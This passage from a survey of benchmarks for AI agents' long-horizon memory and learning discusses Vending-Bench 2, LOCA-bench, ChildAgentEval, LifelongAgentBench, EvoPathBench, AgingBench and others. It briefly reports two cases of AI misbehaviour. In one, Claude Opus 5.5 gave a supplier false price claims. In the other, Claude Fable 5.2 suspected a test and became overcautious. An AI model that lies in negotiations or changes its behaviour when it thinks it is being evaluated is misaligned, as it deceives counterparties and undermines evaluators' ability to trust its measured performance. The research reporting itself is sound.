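A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that full windows cause failure either. An agent that wastes many messages in its first few days will fill its window early and may well fail early for the same reason.

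A limited context window can also hurt performance in more than one way. A long input may distract the model, and failures should then start while the window is filling. If the problem is instead that the model loses facts it needs when old text drops out, failures should start after the window is full. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, which counts against distraction but is consistent with lost facts.

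The logs are better evidence of why the agents failed. Agents misread delivery emails that were only a few days old and so probably still in view. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them. These agents mostly failed by misinterpreting what they could see, which a larger context window would not have fixed.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the results in late 2026

The models in those experiments are out of date, and Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now overcharge or send goods other than those they promised, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries can be late and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online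 summary of the benchmark, the instructions give a context limit of 69,000 tokens, after which the harness trims the history. The cap remains, but the leaderboard gives only one score per model, so it does not compare different caps.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the mid-November standings in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 on Astra's average, larger than the gap between the two, so their order is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, although it was among the strongest models on general benchmarks.

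The new version has no proper human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon made roughly a quarter of that.

The collapses of 2025 no longer determine the ranking. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and are good at finding low prices. A high score therefore reflects bargaining as well as memory, and some of the bargaining is dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results to a new supplier as its old distributor's prices.

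With a smaller context window, Andon Labs would count more of a model's false statements as honest mistakes. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Fable 5.2's low score has yet another explanation. It suspected that it was taking a test, and it recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model thought this was a trap. It placed only orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. 新智元 also mentions poor memory, and cites Andon Labs' view that caution was only part of the problem. The bank balance alone does not show which of these causes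 lowered the score. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark with several sites, makes the same objection to scoring a business only by its final outcome.

### LOCA-bench: the same task in a larger environment

Running a business for longer brings new problems as well as more text. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tried to change only the amount of text. They took 15 tasks from Toolathlon, an existing agent benchmark, and built each one in seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The instruction, the tools and the way answers are checked stay the same across sizes.

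In one task, the agent has to compile a student's final exams into a spreadsheet. Some exam details are in course announcements and others are in emails. A program generates the courses, exams and messages from templates. Its settings control the number of courses, the amount of irrelevant text around them and the number of exceptions, such as courses without an exam. A script measures the size of an environment by calling the tools, collecting all the output an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. Zeng and colleagues made five versions of every task at every size, which gives 75 runs per model and size. A run succeeds only if the final state of the environment is exactly right.

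The table shows the percentage of successful runs for five of the seven models, with nothing added to help them manage their context.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
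| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Part of the decline occurs because the harness drops the oldest part of the history once a model reaches its context limit, which affects DeepSeek first. But Gemini 3 Flash still fell from 64% to 17%, even though its context window could hold the largest environment four times over. These models are about a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

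Judging by the logs, agents stop looking too early. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no matches and concluded that there weren't any. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing at around 96,000 tokens, while the environment kept getting larger. Agents also made mistakes with information they had already found. One read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

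LOCA-bench does not completely isolate the effect of length, because a larger environment usually contains more work. Suppose an agent enters each exam correctly 99% of the time, however much text it has read. With all-or-nothing scoring, its success rate would still fall from about 90% on a schedule of ten exams to about 37% on a schedule of a hundred. Since the generator controls the number of courses and the amount of irrelevant text separately, researchers could isolate the effect of length by adding only irrelevant text.

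### How much better context management recovered

Zeng and colleagues then tried six ways of helping the agent at 128,000 tokens. In three of them, the harness shortens the history by deleting old tool results, deleting old reasoning, or using compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the full history. The other three give the agent more control by letting it see how much room is left in its context window, keep notes in files, or write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result.

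| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Show remaining room | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Call tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

The best method for each model recovered only part of the loss. GPT-5.2 lost 33 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens and recovered 11 of them. Gemini recovered 12 of 43, and DeepSeek 13 of 68. With 75 runs per figure, the margin of error is too wide for differences of two or three points to mean much.

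Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three models. A short program can go through every page of a catalogue without putting each page in the context window, and it prevents the agent from stopping after the first 100 products.

The three methods that shorten the history look weak, but the test was hardly fair for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The harness applied the methods to these models only when the context reached 200,000 tokens. Their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens without these methods, so the harness presumably shortened nothing in many runs. DeepSeek's threshold was 100,000 tokens, and it did use compaction. Its runs then grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, and its score rose by 2.6 points, or two more successes out of 75.

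The total amount of text is also a crude measure of difficulty. In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logs of up to four million tokens in which a player tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, from feedback on earlier guesses. The model answers questions about the log but does not play the game, so the test is closer to MemoryAgentBench than to LOCA-bench. For each question, they measured how much of the log a model must read to collect the evidence. With logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 got 68% right when this stretch averaged about 540 tokens and 25% when it averaged about 11,400. The kinds of question also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Fang and colleagues also tested memory systems, including Mem0, on a small Qwen model, and at most lengths the model did better without them. They suggest that summaries and searches leave out clues, when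 a model needs all of them to solve these puzzles.

### ChildAgentEval: limits modelled on children

In Vending-Bench and LOCA-bench, a good agent overcomes the limit on how much it can keep in view, but in ChildAgentEval that limit is meant to lower the score. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*. It tests whether an agent can perform like a child of a given age, which might be useful in a tutor that has to judge what a pupil can follow. Its ten web-based tests are modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test, and cover language, visual reasoning, working memory and processing speed.

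Each agent took the tests under two conditions, for target ages of about 7, 10, 13 and 16. In the first, its instructions simply gave an age. In the second, the harness also applied five filters:

- The vocabulary filter keeps younger agents from using academic concepts and complicated sentences.
- The working-memory mask restricts what the agent retains from one web page to the next, or adds noise to it.
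- The reasoning filter limits younger agents to matching what they can observe, while older ones may form and check hypotheses.
- The visual filter makes younger agents easier to mislead with, for example, the height of an object.
- The social filter limits younger agents to a first-person point of view when they explain social rules.

Shen and colleagues based the settings on speech and writing by children and teenagers. They measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary, then had a language model turn the results into a profile for each age group. The profile includes processing speed, but none of the five filters acts on it directly.

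The working-memory mask matters most in two tests where the agent has to repeat or rearrange sequences of digits and letters. The sequences appear on separate pages, so the agent cannot read them off when it answers. WMF-AM, by comparison, leaves the whole sequence in view.

Without filters, telling a model its age made no difference to its memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on the digit test at every age. With the filters, it scored 0.47 out of 1 at the youngest age, then 0.58, 0.63 and 1.00 as the age increased. GPT-5.4 still got full marks at every age with the filters, so either they removed nothing it needed or they did not take effect.

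The mismatch is clearer when the models are compared with real children. On the Wechsler scale, 100 is average for a child's age and the standard deviation is 15. Measured against seven-year-olds, both models scored 180 for working memory without filters. With filters, Gemini fell to 122, still well above average, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 180.

The agents did worse than children on processing speed, even without any filters. GPT-5.4 scored 79 against the norms for age seven. One of the two speed tests counts how many symbols the agent enters correctly before time runs out, and the agent has to click and type in a simulated browser. The low score may therefore be due more to slow browser control than to slow thinking.

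In the four proprietary models, the filters produced the intended overall rise in scores with age. GPT-5.4's total score with the filters was 0.41 at the youngest age, then 0.42, 0.49 and 0.50. Without them, when its instructions only gave an age, it scored 0.53, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.52. The two open-weight models showed no clear pattern. All five filters were on at once, so we can't tell from the totals how much the memory mask contributed. Shen and colleagues also adjusted the filters' strength on a separate set of items to bring the scores close to children's norms. The rise with age is therefore partly a result of that adjustment and is not independent evidence that the agents think like children.

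ChildAgentEval acknowledges that "architectural bottlenecks prevent the authentic reproduction of human-like memory decay" and that its agents mainly imitate the surface of children's behaviour. A child trying to remember a list of digits may lose some gradually, mix up similar ones or group them to make them easier to remember, whereas a mask deletes text all at once and the model can still read the rest perfectly. A child and an agent may therefore make the same number of mistakes for very different reasons.

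### Whether a cap measures the model, the harness or the cap

A capped score measures all three together, and their effects do not add up. In LOCA-bench, telling the model how much context it had left raised Gemini's success rate by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek's by almost 7. Epoch AI found a similar difference between models on a game-playing benchmark where agents have to rely on notes after each compaction. Epoch normally compacts the history at 250,000 tokens, but it uses a higher threshold for Claude Fable models, the only ones that did significantly better with one. Using the lower threshold for every model would therefore reduce the Fable models' scores more than the others'. On ARC-AGI-3, the same issue arises when choosing whether to keep or discard a model's earlier reasoning.

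The harness can matter more than the choice of model. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at 128,000 tokens in four ways:

| Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Agent, Anthropic's ready-made harness | 26.7 |
| Basic loop, no help | 34.0 |
| Tool calls from code, Zeng and colleagues' version | 40.0 |
| Tool calls from code, Anthropic's version | 49.3 |

The range is almost 23 points, wider than the 17 points between GPT-5.2, the best model at this length, and Gemini 3 Flash in the basic loop. Claude matches GPT-5.2's best result with Anthropic's version but is almost five points behind in the basic loop. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's version works better because it is closer to what Claude encountered in training. Claude Agent did worse than the basic loop because it led the model to hand work to sub-agents that lacked the tools they needed.

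A single cap is still reasonable when it matches the conditions in which people will use the agent. A company that plans to run its agents with a 69,000-token window can learn something from Vending-Bench 2, even if the same models could do more with a million tokens. To support a claim about a model's memory in general, researchers would need to test several backbones at several caps, preferably in more than one harness. LOCA-bench is built for such tests, because its tasks, environments and harnesses are separate parts. Running them on Vending-Bench 2 would be expensive. Andon Labs reports that a run costs about $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so five runs at each of three caps would cost about $1,560 for Sol and $12,150 for Astra.

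## LifelongAgentBench and EvoPathBench: learning across a sequence of tasks

Vending-Bench and LOCA-bench test an agent on one long job at a time. To test whether an agent gets better at a kind of work, researchers can give it many tasks in a set order and let it keep its notes between them. They can build such a sequence from almost any existing benchmark, but the scores are harder to interpret than they look.

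### StreamBench, an early task stream

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) turns seven datasets into streams of tasks, including database queries, Python programming and medical diagnosis. It shuffles each dataset once and gives every agent the tasks in that order. After each answer, the agent is told only whether the answer was correct, which is about as much as a user conveys with a thumbs-down button. The score is the average over the whole stream, so early mistakes count as much as late ones.

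One simple method saved only the agent's correct answers and, with each new task, showed it a few from similar earlier tasks. In the diagnosis stream, where the agent chooses among 49 conditions, average accuracy across three inexpensive models of the time rose from 52.9% to 70.6%. On the other datasets, the gain was 3.6 to 10 points. When the method also saved wrong answers, labeled as wrong, diagnosis accuracy rose only to 54.0%.

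Some of this improvement comes from having any examples at all in the prompt. Wu and colleagues got 61.0% on diagnosis with the same few worked examples throughout.

### How LifelongAgentBench works

Most StreamBench tasks need only one answer. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, built streams in which the agent works through each task in several steps. There are three environments:

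- In the database environment, the agent queries or changes a table. The 500 tasks draw on 22 skills, such as sorting by several columns or putting one query inside another.
- In the operating system environment, the agent types Linux commands. Each of the 500 tasks takes 9 to 12 commands.
- In the knowledge graph environment, the agent answers questions by following links between stored facts. The 396 tasks take 2 to 9 steps.

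The tasks share skills, so experience with one may help with another. Every database skill appears in at least 20 tasks. Zheng and colleagues measure how closely two tasks are related by finding the proportion of each task's skills that the two share. They then take the harmonic mean of these proportions, 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the proportions for the two tasks. For example, if one task needs four skills, another needs six and they share three, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.5 and the relatedness is 0.6.

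Programs check the results. If the task was to change a table, the checker computes a hash, a short code that depends on the table's contents, and compares it with the expected hash. Zheng and colleagues also reviewed a tenth of the tasks by hand.

The harness deletes each table after its task and starts a fresh Linux system for the next one, so only the agent's experience carries over. A mistake in one task therefore can't damage later ones, unlike a wrong purchase in MemoryArena.

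### Where replay stopped helping

The agents learned through experience replay, in which the harness puts the logs of their most recent successes in the prompt. In older work on continual learning, replay usually means retraining a model on past examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, completed with different numbers of logs.

| Logs in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
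|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Operating system | 43 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| Knowledge graph | 28 | 35 | 33 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark settings where the computer ran out of memory. In the database environment, nearly all the gain came from the first four logs. In the operating system environment, the gain had disappeared by 32 logs.

The effect also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B started at 81% and 82% on the database tasks. With four logs, Llama rose to 86% and Qwen fell to 71%.

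Llama's score may have jumped from 19% to 73% mainly because the logs showed it how to format its commands and submit an answer, rather than because it learned database skills. Zheng and colleagues list format errors and missing submissions among the common failures, and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 74% without logs. Researchers could test this explanation by giving Llama four logs that show the right format but involve unrelated skills.

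Zheng and colleagues attribute the limits of replay to irrelevant material and long prompts, and their results by difficulty partly support this. On two-step knowledge graph questions, replaying 16 logs raised success from 48% to 84%, but on seven-step questions, which produce much longer logs, success rose only from 4% to 8%. In the database environment, where logs are short, success rose most on the hard tasks.

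### What group self-consistency added

To make replay work with more logs, Zheng and colleagues used what they call group self-consistency: they divided the logs into groups, ran the model once with each group and took a vote. With 16 logs, Llama-3.1-8B completed 61% of the database tasks with all the logs in one group, 70% with four groups and 75% with 16 groups of one log each. The average input fell from 17,874 tokens to 2,888.

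That average appears to be for a single prompt, because a prompt with one log takes 1,773 tokens in the same experiment. Sixteen prompts of 2,888 tokens total about 46,000 tokens, more than two and a half times the length of the single long prompt. Grouping therefore prevents the computer from running out of memory, but it probably increases the total text the model has to process.

The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. In the main experiment, the same model scored 75% with 16 ungrouped logs, as high as with grouping. The paper doesn't explain why its two figures for this setting differ by 14 points. Voting can also improve answers without any past experience. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77% with 16 groups, but it had scored 76% with no logs and no vote.

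### Evo-Memory: old datasets as streams

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, compared more than ten memory methods on sequences of tasks made from existing datasets. For each task, the agent searches its memory, uses what it finds to answer and then stores the new experience. One of the team's own methods, ExpRAG, retrieves similar past tasks. Another, ReMem, also lets the agent pause mid-task to delete or reorganise memories.

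On exam questions and tool use, memory helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 54% without it, 59% with ExpRAG and 58% with ReMem. The differences were much larger in four simulated worlds, where the agent has to carry out instructions such as household chores:

| Method, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 24 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action | 57 |
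| ExpRAG | 63 |
| ReMem | 78 |

ReAct has no persistent memory, yet it accounts for more than half of the rise from 24% to 78%. ReMem also alternates reasoning and action, so its lead over the plain baseline is larger than what it gained from earlier tasks. A fairer comparison would be between ReMem and the same agent with its memory emptied before every task.

ReMem's gains were larger on datasets whose tasks resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude. An agent whose score stays flat over a sequence of unrelated exam questions may therefore still be able to learn.

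Wei and colleagues also sorted tasks by difficulty in two of the worlds. ExpRAG completed 57% of the tasks when they were ordered from easy to hard and 69% when they were ordered from hard to easy. The tasks were the same, so testing only one order would have given a misleading idea of how well the method works.

### Why a rising average does not establish learning

Suppose an agent uses the stock-keeping program for three weeks, and its tasks are split evenly between exports and reports. In one run it keeps its notes, and in another the harness erases them before each task. The table gives invented success rates in per cent.

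| Week | Exports, notes kept | Exports, notes erased | Reports, notes kept | Reports, notes erased | Average, notes kept | Average, notes erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average rises from 50% to 70% both with and without notes, so the tasks must have become easier, and the rise is not evidence of learning. If the weeks came in the opposite order, the average without notes would fall from 70% to 50%, and an agent that was learning might show a flat or falling curve.

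The averages also hide the notes' effect on each type of task. By week 3, the agent's success rate was 20 points higher on exports and 20 points lower on reports than it was without notes. Perhaps the agent had recorded a workaround for exports and was applying it to reports, where it did harm. The report scores alone don't show this harm because they stayed at 50% with notes, while they rose to 70% in the run without them.

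The run with erased notes is a memory-reset control. In the notation of the update rule, the average effect of memory over a stream is

(1/N) · Σ [score(xᵢ; θ, sᵢ₋₁) − score(xᵢ; θ, s₀)]

Both runs must allow the same number of attempts and the same reasoning steps, or the difference between them will reflect more than memory. Even then, the result applies to only one order of tasks, so researchers should repeat the comparison with several shuffled orders. They can do this when the tasks are separate, but not when each assignment builds on earlier ones, as in the task ladders of the Continual Learning Exam.

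A third control is a held-out test, a fixed set of tasks that the agent never learns from. Researchers freeze a copy of the agent's memory at several points in the stream and run the same test with each copy. The difficulty stays constant, and the agent can't succeed by looking up a task it has already solved. Learn2Play Bench instead measures learning gain and learning slope over repeated games.

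### How EvoPathBench works

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoPathBench, a collection of 1,800 short streams of simulated trading, with held-out tests and a baseline without learning. In each episode, the agent starts with cash and some units of an asset and can trade at three points over 24 time steps. Its score is its percentage return, minus penalties for breaking trading rules or letting losses grow too large.

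The simulated prices imitate real data from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The markets fall into six families, such as one where prices keep moving in the same direction and another where they drift back towards an underlying value.

A stream has five learning episodes. After each one, the agent can update its memory or its skill document, a set of written instructions it reads before later decisions. The harness then freezes a copy and tests it on held-out episodes. The harness also runs a test before any learning, so there are six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅.

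At each checkpoint, Lin and colleagues take the learning agent's score and subtract the score of an agent that went through the same stream of tasks without updating anything. They also rerun the learning agent with its memory switched off to check that any gain depends on the memory.

The streams follow three patterns:

- An accumulation stream has five episodes from one family. The held-out tests use new episodes from that family, some similar to the learning episodes and some with changed conditions, such as different opponents.
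- An interference stream has two episodes from one family, then three from others. The agent takes the same test on the original family at K₂ and K₅, before and after the unrelated episodes.
- A reversal stream has three episodes under one rule and two under the opposite rule. The test follows the new rule, and the agent takes it before seeing any example of that rule, after one example and after two.

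### What EvoPathBench found

Lin and colleagues tested ten methods with two large models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. The table compares six of them with the agent that never updated. The figures appear to be percentage points of return. A negative number in the forgetting column is good because it means a smaller loss than the baseline's.

| Method | Similar episodes | Changed conditions | Forgetting | After reversal |
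|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.28 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | +0.23 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
| Recent logs in the prompt | +0.54 | −0.06 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Single-evidence memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.72 |

Lin and colleagues' own method, SkillBoost, gained most on new episodes. All five methods that write skill documents did better on similar episodes than under changed conditions, where three fell below the baseline. Their documents probably included advice that suited only the markets the agent had already seen.

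The forgetting results show why a baseline is necessary. The agent that never updated had learned nothing to forget, but it still did worse on the second test than on the first in 23.6% of cases because its trades varied from run to run. SkillOpt declined slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but in those cases it fell by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. Most of the other methods lost less than the baseline, perhaps because a stored rule makes trading more consistent.

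None of the methods reliably adapted to a reversed rule. No improvement was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Single-evidence memory, which can adopt a rule after one episode, improved the most, but it started 0.63 points below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it.

One reversal stream shows how protection against forgetting can block a useful update. SkillBoost tests each proposed document on past tasks and rejects it if too many scores fall. It rejected one proposal that gained 12.1 points on the first task under the new rule because scores on the earlier tasks, which followed the old rule, fell by an average of 2.9 points.

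### How much order and chance mattered

Lin and colleagues also gave three methods the same five learning episodes in different orders. The table shows their gains at K₅.

| Method | Original order | Reversed | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 |
| Consolidated memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

Each of the three methods came first in one of the orders, so a comparison based on one stream could favour any of them. The experiment gave each method only ten opportunities to update in each order, so it is weak evidence about the averages over many streams.

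Chance also affects a single test. Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost document 50 times on each of two held-out episodes. It beat the baseline 43 times on the similar episode and lost to it 48 times on the one with changed conditions. SkillBoost's average gain under changed conditions is positive, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one document will perform.

At list prices, the main experiments cost about 36,000 yuan, or roughly $5,000. They used 1.84 billion tokens. Updating memories and skills took only 106 million of these, and running and testing the agents took most of the rest.

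All of these results come from trading, where luck strongly affects returns. Lin and colleagues chose trading because they could reverse a rule precisely and score every decision. Forgetting may be easier to detect in work with clear right and wrong answers, such as programming.

### Forgetting and negative transfer in SeqMem-Eval

In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used questions and tasks of that kind. Their method, SeqMem-Eval, compares the average score over a stream with the score on held-out tasks, and retests earlier tasks as the memory changes. The table gives results for the small model Qwen3-8B without memory and with ExpeL, which writes general rules from its successes and failures.

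| Tasks | Stream, no memory | Stream, ExpeL | Held-out, no memory | Held-out, ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 81.8 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | 68.6 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Software tools | 64.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 73.3 |
| Engineering | 50.3 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Physics | 65.6 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 72.1 |
| Household chores | 52.9 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 62.5 |

ExpeL gained at least nine points on every stream but nothing on held-out programming and mathematics. Much of the difference is due to retries. During the stream, this version of ExpeL could attempt each task up to three times and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. A version with one attempt per task gained 3.3 points on the engineering stream, compared with 16.9 for the version with retries.

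All four memory methods that Dong and colleagues tested did worse than no memory on the held-out chores. There were only 24 chores, so ExpeL's loss of 12.5 points amounts to three tasks. Stronger evidence of negative transfer comes from agents that built up a memory on mathematics problems and then answered physics questions. They scored consistently below the same model without memory, whichever method they used.

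Dong and colleagues also checked whether later experience helps with earlier tasks, an effect known as backward transfer. For a delay of t updates, it is the average of

score(xᵢ; θ, sᵢ₊ₜ) − score(xᵢ; θ, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the memory at the time of the original attempt. With t = 1, the agent repeats a task immediately after storing its experience of it. Even then, the gain was often below five points and sometimes negative. The agents had saved something about the task, but often nothing that helped them solve it.

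Dong and colleagues measure forgetting as the agent's best result so far on a task minus its latest result. This score generally grew as the agents made more updates, but it can grow even without forgetting. Suppose an agent has no memory and gets each task right 70% of the time, at random. After two tests, it has succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, so its forgetting score is 91 − 70 = 21%. After five tests, the score is almost 30%. Real agents are less random, but some of the measured growth may still be due to chance. Subtracting the score of an agent without memory, as Lin and colleagues do, would correct for this.

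The simplest memory methods also used more than four times as many tokens as the model alone, and one method used 36 times as many while performing about as well as others that used far fewer.

### Decline after deployment

An agent can also become less reliable when nobody expects it to learn new skills. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated assistants that talk to users over 50 to 200 sessions and have to remember facts such as budgets and project decisions. Their benchmark, AgingBench, asks about these facts at intervals. It separates four kinds of decline, and the figures below are from runs of 50 sessions:

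- Compression means that facts disappear as the agent rewrites its memory. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory made of summaries had lost 88% of the facts by the end. Systems that stored the original text lost none.
- Interference means that similar facts get in the way of the right one. When agents searched the original text, accuracy fell by 37 points although every fact was still there. They rarely admitted that they didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.
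- Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent gives the old version. A system called MemoryOS did this for 87% of changed facts.
- Maintenance failures follow events such as a change of model. One memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been rewriting lost a further 64% of its facts after a different model took over at session 30.

No memory system did best on all four. A stronger model helped only with the steps that the model itself performs. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, agents that wrote their own notes gave outdated answers for 6% of changed facts, down from 50%. MemoryOS barely improved, from 87% to 85%, because the current version of the fact often didn't reach the model.

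Zhu and colleagues locate failures by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect versions. For example, suppose an agent scores 50% normally, 70% when it receives the right entries from its own memory, and 95% when it receives the right passages from the original conversations. Poor searching then accounts for 20 points and poor note-taking for 25. The remaining 5 points come from questions the agent gets wrong even when given the right passages.

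These declines come from generated conversations into which Zhu and colleagues inserted a chosen number of similar and changed facts. The results can show which designs are vulnerable to which problem, but not how fast an assistant's performance would decline with real users.

The direct questions may also make the agents look better than they are. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave the agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

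## Learn2Play Bench: learning invented rules over repeated games

An agent can improve at a task without learning anything new, because practice may only bring out knowledge its backbone already had from training. Suppose the stock-keeping program is a popular product whose manual is all over the web. After a few tasks the agent recognises the program, writes its name in its notes and does well from then on. This would count as learning under a memory-reset control, because the agent does worse when the harness erases the note.

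Well-known games raise the same problem. *lmgame-Bench*, which tests models on popular video games, lists contamination from training data among the main obstacles to using them. *GameBoyWorlds* partly addresses this by including obscure fan-made games, which models are less likely to have seen. Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, had already proposed using games to measure learning from experience, and compared models with people. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, designed 20 text games whose rules do not come from any existing game.

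### How the games work

The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions. It picks an action, reads what happened and continues until the game ends with a score. Nobody tells it the rules, and some of them contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, for example, where the player is trying to get promoted, stealing a colleague's lunch helps and working hard does not.

In another game, Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king at three banquets and scores points for each dish he accepts. Each menu has eight dishes. In the version that Li and colleagues scored, the king wants food that is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. He doesn't care how salty, sour or hot it is. Every menu has at least one dish that meets only four of his five conditions, so a player with an almost correct theory can still choose wrong.

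The player gets only three reactions per episode, so it has to combine evidence from several episodes. In one trial, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted in two episodes and worked out that sourness didn't matter. It then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on every menu in three of its five episodes, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others.

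Poisoner is one of ten re-shuffled games, in which the visible situation changes between episodes but the underlying rules do not. In Poisoner, the king's menus change while his tastes stay the same. The other ten games are fixed. In Dungeon, for example, the player explores the same 20 rooms every time and can gradually improve an escape route.

Agents play most games for five episodes, but they play five games that proved hard in pilot runs for ten episodes. Each agent plays three trials of every game and starts each trial with no memory of the others. A trial is therefore a short task stream made up of one game.

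### Max, Mean, Learning Gain and Learning Slope

Li and colleagues divide each raw score by a reference score for that game, usually the best possible result, and multiply by 100. They then calculate four measures:

- Max is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the three trials. Peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a Max of 60.
- Mean is the average score over all episodes.
- Learning Gain is the average of the last k episodes minus the average of the first k. For a game of T episodes, k is the smaller of 3 and T/2 rounded down, which makes it 2 for the five-episode games and 3 for the ten-episode ones.
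- Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

If yₜ is the score in episode t, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the episode numbers and scores, the slope is

Σ (t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70. Its Max is 70 and its Mean is 46. Its Learning Gain is (60 + 70)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 65 − 25 = 40. Its Learning Slope is

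(−2·20 − 1·30 + 0·50 + 1·60 + 2·70) / 10 = 13

The score in the third episode affects neither the gain nor the slope.

The slope also depends on the number of episodes in a game. A steady rise from 20 to 70 has a slope of 12.5 over five episodes but only 5.6 over ten. The hard games therefore tend to contribute smaller slopes, even when an agent improves just as much on them.

In the overall results, each of the five hard games counts three times as much as each of the other fifteen games, so each group makes up half of the total.

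### The highest scorer and the fastest improver

Li and colleagues compared eleven backbones in OpenCode, an open-source harness built for programming that lets the model run commands and keep files.

| Backbone | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
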